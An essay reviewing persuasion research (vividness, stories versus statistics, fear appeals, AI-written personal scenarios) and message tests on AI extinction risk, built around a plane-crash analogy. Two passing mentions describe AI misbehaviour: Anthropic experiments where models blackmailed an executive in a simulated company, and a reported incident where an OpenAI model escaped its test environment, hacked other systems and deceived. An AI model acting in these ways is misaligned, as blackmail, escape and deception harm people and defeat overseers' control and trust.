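The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. In 1980 they called information vivid if it is likely to hold attention and excite the imagination because it is emotionally interesting, concrete and easy to picture, and close to the reader in time, space or the senses. Braddock, Schumann and colleagues (2022), in *The Moderating Effects of “Dark” Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, repeat an older objection that this definition mixes the features of a message with its effects, since emotional interest and mental images occur in the reader. The definition also makes claims about vividness hard to test, because if a detailed message bores everyone, a defender can say that it wasn't vivid.

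Braddock and colleagues prefer to define vividness as how specific a message is about people, their actions, the circumstances and the results. This definition separates vividness from emotion, but making a message more vivid without changing anything else is still difficult. They cite an experiment in which the dull version mentioned "an increase in the probability of an accident" and the vivid one "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents". The second phrase is more specific, but it also describes worse accidents, and a high risk instead of an increase that might be tiny. A reader who worries more after the second phrase may be responding to these differences in meaning. The plane comparison has the same problem, because it adds engineers who know the aircraft and leaves out the benefits of the trip.

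### What the vividness experiments found

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the early experiments in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect, as studied until then, was "weak if existent at all". In 1988 they and two other researchers, Collins and Wood, suggested why people believe in it anyway. In two experiments, participants rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a dull one, but it changed their own attitudes no more than the dull one did. People who call the plane comparison powerful may therefore be describing how they expect it to affect others, while their own view has barely changed.

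A later review, Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016), was more favourable. It combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages improved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations and strengthened intentions by 0.39. A standard deviation measures how much people in a group differ from one another. An effect of 0.31 means that the average person who got the vivid message ended up with a more favourable attitude than about 62% of those who got the dull one, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

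The true effect is probably smaller. When Blondé and Girandola removed the experiments with the most extreme results, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22, which would put the average reader of a vivid message ahead of 57% to 59% of the others. They described their findings as unchanged because both effects were still statistically significant, but each had shrunk by almost half. Effects also tended to be larger in the smaller experiments, a common sign that researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Blondé and Girandola thought this unlikely because a formal test for it was negative, though only narrowly.

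In these experiments, vividness improved attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as a disease. Extinction is clearly an unpleasant topic, and none of the experiments was about a danger of that kind, so campaigners on AI have another reason to be cautious about relying on vivid messages.

Some vivid messages backfired. Frey and Eagly (1993) found that people agreed less with a recorded editorial when its language was concrete, and they argued that the colourful details had distracted listeners from the argument. Kisielius and Sternthal (1984), in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments*, proposed a different explanation, that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information that comes to mind is favourable. A reader who already thinks AI doom is silly may respond to a vivid disaster scenario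 by thinking of more reasons to dismiss it.

### Why an average can't predict the next message

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, brought together 30 meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and about 280,000 people. Each meta-analysis combined experiments that compared two versions of a message, such as one with a story and one without. O'Keefe and Hoeken expressed every difference as a correlation, where 0 means the two versions persuade equally well. The average in a typical meta-analysis was only 0.10.

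If half of all readers accept what a message recommends, a correlation of 0.10 means that 55% accept the better version and 45% accept the other, a gap of 10 percentage points. The table converts some of their results in this way.

| Choice of message | Average advantage, in points | Range expected for 95% of similar new studies |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid instead of dull | 15 | −17 to +44 |
| Story instead of no story | 7 | −11 to +24 |
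| Strong threat instead of weak | 10 | −40 to +55 |
| Danger described as more severe | 12 | −11 to +33 |
| Remedy described as more effective | 20 | −15 to +50 |
| Reader described as more able to act | 20 | −14 to +50 |
| More evidence instead of less | 23 | +4 to +40 |

(The figure for vividness comes from Blondé and Girandola's own data on attitudes, so it doesn't confirm their result independently.)

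The right-hand column is a *prediction interval*, the range in which the effect of the next similar study will probably fall. It is much wider than the uncertainty about the average effect. The average advantage of vivid messages is almost certainly between 9 and 21 points, so they do persuade slightly better overall. But effects vary so much between studies that the dull version would persuade better in roughly one new comparison in six. The figure would be about one in five for stories and about one in three for strong threats.

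O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for conditions under which vividness reliably works by dividing the experiments according to features of the message and the audience. For 211 of the 214 combinations of two conditions they examined, the range still included effects in both directions. Somebody who wants to know whether the plane comparison persuades people will therefore have to test it.

O'Keefe and Hoeken emphasise that these numbers describe the *difference* between two messages. Two versions that work equally well may both work very well. A bare report of the AI survey might alarm readers so much that the plane analogy would add little.

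Only two of the 30 choices had a range that stayed above zero. One is a sales technique in which the seller confuses the customer with odd wording and then restates the offer. The other is giving more evidence. A campaigner with room for one more paragraph would probably do better to add another reason to believe the 10% than a better description of the crash.

### Stories and frightening messages

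Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called being absorbed in a story *narrative transportation*. Absorbed readers picture the events, feel for the characters and argue less with what they read. Green and Brock found that the more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs about the real world agreed with the story, even when they knew it was fiction. The plane comparison is a few sentences long and has no characters, so it can't absorb anyone for long. Narrative transportation is more relevant to long scenarios such as AI 2027.

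How well stories persuade depends on what researchers compare them with. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined many experiments and found that stories moved beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the view they expressed. But the comparison groups had read nothing on the subject, so the result shows only that a story persuades more than no message. Campaigners who have already decided to say something must choose between a story and another kind of message, and stories have an average advantage of 7 points in that comparison, as the table shows.

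Research on fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by frightening people, has the same difficulty. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) found in a large meta-analysis that fear appeals generally work. But O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that some of the meta-analysis's comparison groups received a milder message and others received none. When only strong and weak threats are compared, the average advantage is 10 points, and the range is the widest in the table.

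Telling people that a remedy works, or that they can use it, seems to help more than making the danger sound worse. A common explanation is that frightened people who see nothing they can do try to get rid of the fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. Readers of the plane comparison can't avoid AI the way a passenger can refuse to board. Some may therefore find the plane frightening and then lose interest in the subject, although experiments on smoking or seat belts are weak evidence for this.

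Stories may also affect intentions more than beliefs. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. The proposed explanation is that beliefs depend mainly on reasoning and intentions more on feeling. This would fit the pattern in which dread changes a person's choice but not their estimate. But O'Keefe's earlier work found that differences between messages were about the same size whichever outcome researchers measured, so the distinction is uncertain. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Freling, Yang and colleagues found instead that statistics worked better when people had little emotional involvement, and anecdotes worked better when a threat was severe or personal.

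### What remains after a day

Nearly all these experiments measured a message's effect immediately. *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann, 2024) found that a day's delay makes a large difference, because people forget statistics much faster than stories.

Their main experiment, which the 2022 working paper describes in detail, had 985 participants. Each person learned about three imaginary products, such as a restaurant, and guessed the probability that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. They knew that every possible share of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible first guess was 50%. For one product they then got a statistic, for example that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they got a story, with a single review and six or seven sentences about the customer's experience. In one story, a customer named Justin had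 stale fish, sushi that fell apart and a rude waiter. For the third product they got no information.

Participants gave their estimates immediately and again the next day, with a chance to win $30 for accuracy. They knew in advance that the information would matter on both days. They learned nothing new in between, so any change in their estimates had to come from memory.

| | Statistic | Story |
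|---|---|---|
| Shift in belief immediately | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Shift in belief one day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the shift that remained | 27% | 68% |
| People who remembered what kind of information they got and whether it was good or bad | 27% | 61% |

The statistic had slightly more influence than the story at first, but a day later the story had more than twice as much influence as the statistic. Only 7% of people could repeat the statistic correctly, while 45% mentioned details from the story without being prompted.

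Graeber and colleagues think that stories last because their details make them distinctive. Review counts look alike, so people confuse them or can't recall them, but few people confuse the story about Justin's sushi with another. Several further experiments support this explanation. The gap between stories and statistics grew when participants had to keep track of six products instead of three, and stories lasted less well when they resembled one another. Emotion seems to have mattered less, since people still remembered 49% of stories with neutral content, compared with 27% of statistics.

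Stories and statistics had almost equally lasting effects among people who correctly remembered what they had been told. People had mostly forgotten the statistics, but those who remembered them did not discount them.

A statistic can also affect belief for longer if people attach a picture to it. When Graeber and colleagues asked participants to imagine a typical review as they read the numbers, their beliefs shifted by the same amount at first, but more of the shift remained the next day. The plane comparison might help readers remember the survey in the same way, but they may also remember the plane and forget the number. "Half the engineers say there is at least a 10% chance of a crash" contains two figures that are easy to mix up, and a reader who vaguely remembers that half the engineers expected a crash will recall a much higher risk than the survey supports. Nobody seems to have tested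 which happens.

In a policy brief with the same title, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) advise giving people statistics shortly before they act and stories when there will be a delay. This is good advice for influencing people, but anyone who wants to inform them has reason to repeat the numbers, because a story that doesn't represent the evidence will still affect beliefs after the accurate figures have faded from memory.

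### Stories that people know are irrelevant

In Graeber's experiments, a story contained genuine information about the product, but the plane story contains no information about AI beyond the survey result it includes. Most readers know this, so one might expect them to ignore the crash when they estimate the danger.

Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, tested whether people can disregard information once they learn it is irrelevant. Their 1,500 participants estimated the share of analysts who had a good opinion of each of several imaginary companies. Before each estimate, they saw one analyst's verdict, either alone or with a supporting story, and knew there was an even chance that it concerned a different company. They then found out whether it did. If so, they had learned nothing about the company in question and should have returned to their original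 estimate.

Only about 1 percentage point of the shift remained after a bare verdict, compared with 4.2 points after a story. The difference persisted when participants knew from the start that the story was irrelevant, so reluctance to give up an opinion they had already formed doesn't fully explain it. It disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone. Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story with a strong positive or negative tone makes people imagine a good or bad company, and that they can't fully undo this afterwards.

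People were also more confident after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant verdicts, although their estimates were further from the correct answer. About a third of the effect came from people who said the story hadn't influenced them.

This is some of the best evidence that a vivid story can change a stated probability without giving a reason to change it. But the effect was small, about 3 points on estimates that started near 50%, and we can't infer from it how much an estimate of 5% would change. The stories were also supposedly about a company of the same kind, so they were easier to confuse with the real subject than a plane is with an AI system. The plane comparison could shift readers' estimates in a similar way, but probably only modestly.

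### Personal scenarios written with AI

A language model can now write a different scene for each reader, set in that person's town and with their family in it, instead of one scene for everybody. Three experiments published in 2026, one on climate change and two on other risks, tested whether these personal scenarios make messages about distant dangers more persuasive.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, studied 1,654 American parents. All read about two versions of 2050, one in which society had acted on climate change and one in which it had done too little. Some read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters in the voice of a stranger living in 2050 or of their own child, using the child's name, age and location.

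Both kinds of letter made parents feel more empathy for people in the future, but not more fearful or more motivated to act. Support for climate policies was almost the same as in the report group, differing by at most 0.05 points on a seven-point scale. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. The share who donated was 3 percentage points higher with letters from a stranger and 4 points higher with letters from the child, differences small enough to be chance. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on donations, but it found no evidence that a letter from one's own child works better than one from a stranger.

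The analysis included only parents who had opened both scenarios, which left 659 people in the report group but 515 and 480 in the two letter groups. If the groups were about equal in size at the start, many more people gave up on the letters. Those who remained were probably more interested, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were.

The letters did appear to change one belief. Parents who read them rated the good future as less likely than parents who read the report did, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. This may be because a detailed happy future gives readers more to doubt. The letters did not appear to change how likely the bad future seemed. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, it is a problem for campaigners, who usually want people to believe that a better outcome is possible.

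The other two experiments had more success. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some future event. Participants first described their circumstances, and the system used their answers to write an opening. Participants then continued the story, and whenever they paused, the system suggested the next few words, which they could accept or ignore.

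One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. In the story, participants needed a medical specialist but faced a 14-month wait because the government had cut training grants. The other experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, Ashkinaze and colleagues compared these writers with people who read a professionally written story on the same issue and with people who used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

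| Effect of writing a personal scenario, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading a story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

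The risk felt closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments. Attitudes to policy changed a lot for satellites but little for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people had firmer opinions on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage and divided people more along political lines. For science funding, the effect on attitudes came almost entirely from participants who knew little about the subject. If this explanation is right, a personal scenario about AI would have changed attitudes more a few years ago than after the publicity of September 2026.

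Part of the change may have come from information. About a third of the favourable comments on the satellite exercise mentioned learning that something depends on satellites, often card payments. Learning this is a good reason to care more about protecting satellites. The experiment can't separate the effect of learning it from the effect of imagining being stuck in a shop without cash.

Ashkinaze and colleagues measured feelings of closeness and stated attitudes immediately after the exercise. They asked how people intended to vote, but they did not observe any action or ask how likely a cyberattack was. Their results therefore don't conflict with those for the climate letters, which also produced a feeling of connection but had disappointing effects on policy support and real donations.

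The 14-month wait was among the details that participants most often praised for making the problem real, and also among those they most often rejected as unbelievable. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one person called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so involved in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about the policy. A specific detail in an AI scenario gives readers both something to picture and a claim to dispute, and the writer can't easily know in advance which they will do.

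## What experiments on messages about AI danger have found

Few of the experiments so far were about AI, but researchers and campaign groups have also tested warnings about AI itself. Their results range from almost no change to an 11-point rise in people's extinction estimates. The largest changes come from tests without a comparison group, so the results differ partly because of the methods used.

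### Ten arguments about AI and one about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. One argument was a control. Like the others, it was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

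In the main poll, 65% of people gave the same probability both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average estimate was 24% and the median was 11%. The real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3% on average (presumably percentage points). If the 20% and 15% are shares of all 500 people, about 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in fifteen.

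The music argument raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did, and people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. Perhaps many participants changed their answers more or less at random, or reacted to the introduction and paid little attention to the text below it. The high rating is partly understandable, because it is easy to believe that AI will help make music, and the question didn't ask what the argument was compelling evidence *for*. With only about 45 people per argument, the ranking is also very uncertain.

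The argument from expert opinion did worst. This is a problem for the plane comparison, which relies only on expert opinion. However, the argument's text gave 5% as an example of what experts believe, and a commenter on the post suggested that this figure pulled people's answers down. Someone who has just said 24% and learns that experts say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. The plane comparison could have the same effect on anyone who starts well above 10%.

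Counterarguments made a large difference too. In AI Impacts' first poll, which included counterarguments below each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Forty people is a tiny sample, but the result suggests that a warning may lower people's estimates when they read it next to a rebuttal.

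People who chose from buttons, which included "<1%" and "1-5%", gave much lower estimates than those who typed a number or moved a slider. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Some of the change in any test of this kind therefore comes from imprecise answering, and only a comparison group can show how much.

### Whole articles and headlines

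The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public more aware of extinction risks, found much larger changes in April 2023. It showed each of seven news articles or videos about AI to a different group of 50 Americans. The average estimate of the chance of extinction by AI rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the item. The biggest rise followed an article in Time by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted AI development shut down. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

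A whole article can give more reasons than a short argument, which may explain part of the difference from the AI Impacts polls. But everyone in this test read a warning, and people who are asked the same question again right afterwards can guess which answer the researchers hope for. The Existential Risk Observatory itself suspected that a few very large changes had produced some of the averages. It also asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction, and between about 30% and 52% gave AI more prominence afterwards, as one would expect from people who had read about AI and extinction minutes earlier.

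*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments that did have a comparison group. The three experiments, from 2024, included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and the comparison group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they differed in topic but not in style.

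People who read the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing existential harm than the comparison group did. On a scale from 1 to 5, the difference was 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, it was 0.31 points, about 3% of the range, and the evidence for it was weak once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. They also came to suspect that the "capability" question mixed how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. The experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines make AI seem slightly more dangerous, but we can't convert the result into a change in anyone's extinction estimate.

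Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. They found no consistent sign of this, and people in every group stayed more worried about those harms than about extinction.

Longer texts had a clearer effect in an experiment run at New York University from January to May 2026. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computer science. All of them answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three articles and passing a comprehension test. Four groups read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems.

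A fifth group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" articles: a report on catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper profile of Geoffrey Hinton as he left Google, and Anthropic's account of experiments in which AI models blackmailed an executive in a simulated company. Hou and colleagues chose openly alarming texts because earlier research had suggested that articles stressing the risks of AI can change people's views of it. The table shows the average change on three five-point scales.

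| Question | After the Doomsday articles | After neutral articles (four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| How positive is AI's effect on society? | 2.25 to 1.85, a fall of 0.40 | Rises of 0.05 to 0.13 |
| How much can testing make AI safe? | 2.17 to 1.85, a fall of 0.32 | Rises of 0.13 to 0.27 |
| Might humans lose control of AI? | 3.21 to 3.07, a fall of 0.14 | Falls of 0.29 to 0.75 |

The first two shifts are 10% and 8% of the scale's range, and the evidence for both is strong. In the third row, agreement with statements about losing control of AI fell because the statements were more extreme the second time. Before reading, for example, people judged whether AI can influence opinions, and afterwards whether humans might be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, and least in the Doomsday group, so the drop is not evidence that reading about catastrophe made people less worried.

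Hou and colleagues called the result on control inconclusive because they compared Doomsday readers' answers only with those readers' earlier answers. A comparison with the neutral groups suggests that the articles increased concern about losing control by somewhere between 0.15 and 0.6 points. By the same comparison, the other two effects are also larger than they first appear, at around half a point each. The experiment doesn't show whether the alarming language or the facts in the articles caused these effects, and the researchers didn't ask anyone to estimate the probability of extinction.

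### Changing only the words, the pictures or the date

The New York University experiment was designed mainly to test wording. Hou and colleagues made two versions of each neutral text. One described AI in humanlike terms, saying, for instance, that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". On average, the two versions differed by about 0.03 points in their effect on people's views of AI's social impact, and by about the same on safety testing. The evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other.

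So people's opinions changed with the content of what they read, but hardly changed when the same content was described in humanlike terms. This is some evidence against the idea that readers' opinions depend heavily on wording, but humanlike verbs in a calm explanation of chatbots are much less vivid than a plane crash.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read a sentence saying that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some read one about social progress, and others read both or neither. Separately, participants saw either no pictures or pictures of voice assistants, household robots, or menacing film AIs such as the Terminator.

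Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.41 among people who got the warning and 2.50 among those who got no message, a difference small enough to be chance. Only the progress message, at 2.59, differed reliably from the warning. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but their pairing with the messages did. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who got the warning with the film AIs, and highest, at 2.70, among those who got the progress message with the voice assistants. A frightening image may therefore do little alone but strengthen a warning that people have already read. The Terminator may also remind some people that the danger comes from a film. The Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours free markets over regulation, paid for the research, though the results don't obviously serve that view.

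The plane comparison also makes the danger seem close by asking for a decision now. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of dates with 2,440 American adults, as UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a comparison group got no date.

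Together, the dated versions modestly increased worry about losing jobs to technology, but support for retraining programmes or a basic income barely changed. Only the latest date, 2060, had a statistically significant effect on worry by itself, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable. A date can make a danger feel closer but the warning less credible, and in this case the two effects may have roughly cancelled out. However, the experiment was about unemployment, and claims about 2026 would have sounded more far-fetched in early 2024 than claims about the next few years do now.

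Stories can also change which dangers people think of. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people listed possible harms of AI in medicine, which the researchers sorted into 17 types. People who had no story mostly named a few types, such as worse health and loss of privacy. Their answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly across about 5 types, compared with 8 for people who read a story and 13 for those who also discussed it. The participants didn't estimate how probable the harms were. But if people judge each harm separately, as in the unpacking experiments, a longer list could raise their overall estimate of the risk.

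### The Harvard book event

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares is the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then put common counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and Soares took questions from the audience after that.

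*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended strongly on how much people said they already knew about the subject.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in points |
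|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

If newcomers are responding to the arguments, they should change their minds more than experts, because most of the arguments are new to them. A general mood of alarm should have affected experts too, although they may be better at resisting it. So the larger change among newcomers fits learning somewhat better than fear.

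These results come from few people, however. Respondents chose from seven ranges, most of them 15 or 20 points wide, so nine newcomers each moving up by one 20-point range would account for the whole 12-point average increase. Only two experts changed their answers. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so someone Soares had just persuaded might have felt that they hadn't known much before.

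The event had no comparison group, but the AI Impacts polls give a rough idea of how often people change their answers anyway. About 39% of the Harvard audience changed theirs, close to the 35% in the main AI Impacts poll. But 29 of the 35 people who changed their answers at Harvard raised their estimates, compared with just over half in the poll. Random answering can't easily explain that difference, so the event probably raised the estimates people gave.

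It is harder to say whether the talk raised their private estimates. The answers were anonymous, but people had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped to convince them. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early. The question was also conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so a person could give a high answer while expecting governments to prevent the disaster.

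The audience had also chosen to attend, and Soares and Kestin, the speaker and the moderator, wrote the paper, so they were reporting on the effect of their own event. They disclosed this and listed most of the weaknesses above. The result is still useful as an example of how a sympathetic audience responds to an hour of argument, but we can't infer from it how a newspaper reader would respond to two sentences about a plane.

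Kestin's counterarguments didn't prevent the rise, but the printed counterarguments in the first AI Impacts poll seemed to reverse it. One explanation is that Soares could reply to Kestin.

### Which messages make people want to act

Campaigners usually care more about whether a person will sign a petition or call a politician than about that person's estimate. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Jobs came first overall, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups.

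Because this method compares the messages with each other, one has to finish last even if all of them work, so the existential messages might still have moved many people to act. The result agrees with the survey by Coleman and colleagues, in which extinction did much worse in a ranking of issues than on its own. It doesn't show that people consider extinction unlikely or are unafraid of it, because Trippenbach and colleagues measured neither.

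The researchers attribute the result to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty relating to unfamiliar dangers, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for either explanation in the case of AI. Making a message personal didn't reliably help. One mental health message, in which a user describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme.

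Two of the writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. Seismic had already recommended jobs and children as themes, based on its own earlier survey, so the test supports its existing strategy. But these writers regard extinction as a serious danger and hope that rules prompted by everyday harms will also reduce it, so they did not want the extinction theme to fail.

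Extinction messages may be more convincing when they come with evidence that people can examine. In July and August 2026, the American research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first round's script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

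For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect" and says many participants were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident.

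This agrees with the poor result for expert opinion in the AI Impacts poll, and it makes sense, because a listener who distrusts technology executives can still learn from a real event. But the evidence is thin, because Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any figures for the effect. It also rewrote other parts of the script between the rounds, in one section to acknowledge how much the subject sounds like science fiction. It doesn't name the funder, though the stated aim was to find messages that build support for safety rules. People in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so a more frightening message may not have been needed to build that support.

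### The experiment that is still missing

Some of these tests measured beliefs and others measured worry or support for policies, but few measured all of them in the same people.

| Test | Random comparison group | Probability of extinction | Fear or worry | Views on policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Ratings only | General feelings about AI, in one experiment | Yes |
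| Hou and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | No | Yes | No | Only whether the risk should be a global priority |
| Bingaman and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Menon and Zhang, described by UC Merced | Yes | No | Yes, about jobs | Yes |

No published experiment seems to have kept an extinction statistic the same and changed only how it was presented. Bingaman and colleagues came closest with their pictures, but their warning contained no number. We therefore don't know whether the plane comparison changes anyone's estimate, and claims that it is powerful or manipulative are guesses.

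The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Every participant would read the same true sentence, for example that half of the AI researchers who answered one question in a 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from a failure to control AI. Researchers would then divide them at random into four groups:

- **Percentage.** This group reads only the sentence.
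- **Frequency.** The same sentence says "a 1 in 10 chance" instead of "a 10% chance".
- **Plane crash.** The percentage version continues with a short scene in which half the engineers give the plane at least a 10% chance of crashing, the reader boards, and it crashes.
- **Safe landing.** The scene has the same plane, engineers and odds, with as much detail, but the plane lands and the reader walks out into the terminal.

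The safe landing is the most important addition because comparing the crash only with a bare percentage wouldn't show whether readers were reacting to the crash or to other things they associate with planes, such as the high standard of safety they expect from airlines. If imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely, the crash should raise extinction estimates and the landing should lower them. If the plane itself matters more, both scenes should have similar effects. Other people would first have to rate how detailed and easy to picture each scene is, to check that the two are similarly vivid.

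After reading, participants would rate their fear, give their own extinction estimate and say how strongly they supported particular restrictions on AI. They would all enter the estimate the same way, because people answer differently with buttons than with sliders. Researchers would also ask participants what the survey had found, to separate the effects of fear from those of misreading the number.

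Nearly all the tests above measured only the immediate reaction. Researchers should ask the same questions again about a month later, without showing the text, because people tend to remember stories longer than statistics.

The sample would have to be larger than usual. Ashkinaze and colleagues aimed for 300 people per group in their experiments on personal scenarios, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. If the plane's effect is closer to 0.17, the more cautious estimate of how much vivid messages change attitudes, each group needs about 540 people. If a third of participants don't return for the second survey, researchers would need to start with around 800 per group, or 3,200 in total.

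Even 800 people might be too few to detect a change in the extinction estimate. The arguments in the AI Impacts poll raised estimates by only about 1.3 points. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, researchers would need nearly 6,000 people per group to detect a change that small. A finding of "no effect" from 800 people would rule out a large change in belief, such as a rise from 10% to 20%, but not a small one.

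## When a scenario is a reason to change a credence

Even if the plane comparison raises people's extinction estimates, it may not be a good reason to raise them. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how far an observation should move a credence, is the usual way to judge this. The rule is simplest when stated in odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

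odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone with a 5% credence in extinction hears about the AI Impacts survey for the first time. They think researchers would be twice as likely to give such worried answers if AI were going to cause extinction as if it weren't. Their odds rise from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, or a credence of 9.5%. Then they read the plane comparison. Its likelihood ratio is 1, because Harari and colleagues would presumably have chosen a frightening image whether or not AI is that dangerous, so the credence stays at 9.5%. A reader who started at 5% already knowing about the survey would stay at 5%.

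The same argument applies to any story that people would have written, and that would read just as well, whether or not the danger is real. For example, if people would pay to see films about murderous robots, studios would make them even if AI were safe.

### Fictional evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) applied this to conversations about AI. He found that people often responded by bringing up the Terminator films or *The Matrix*. They didn't believe the films were true, but they reasoned as if the events had happened on some other planet and the only question was whether they would happen on Earth too.

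Yudkowsky once did this himself. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised there was no fact to argue about. The only real evidence was that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps because of what he expected to happen and perhaps for the plot.

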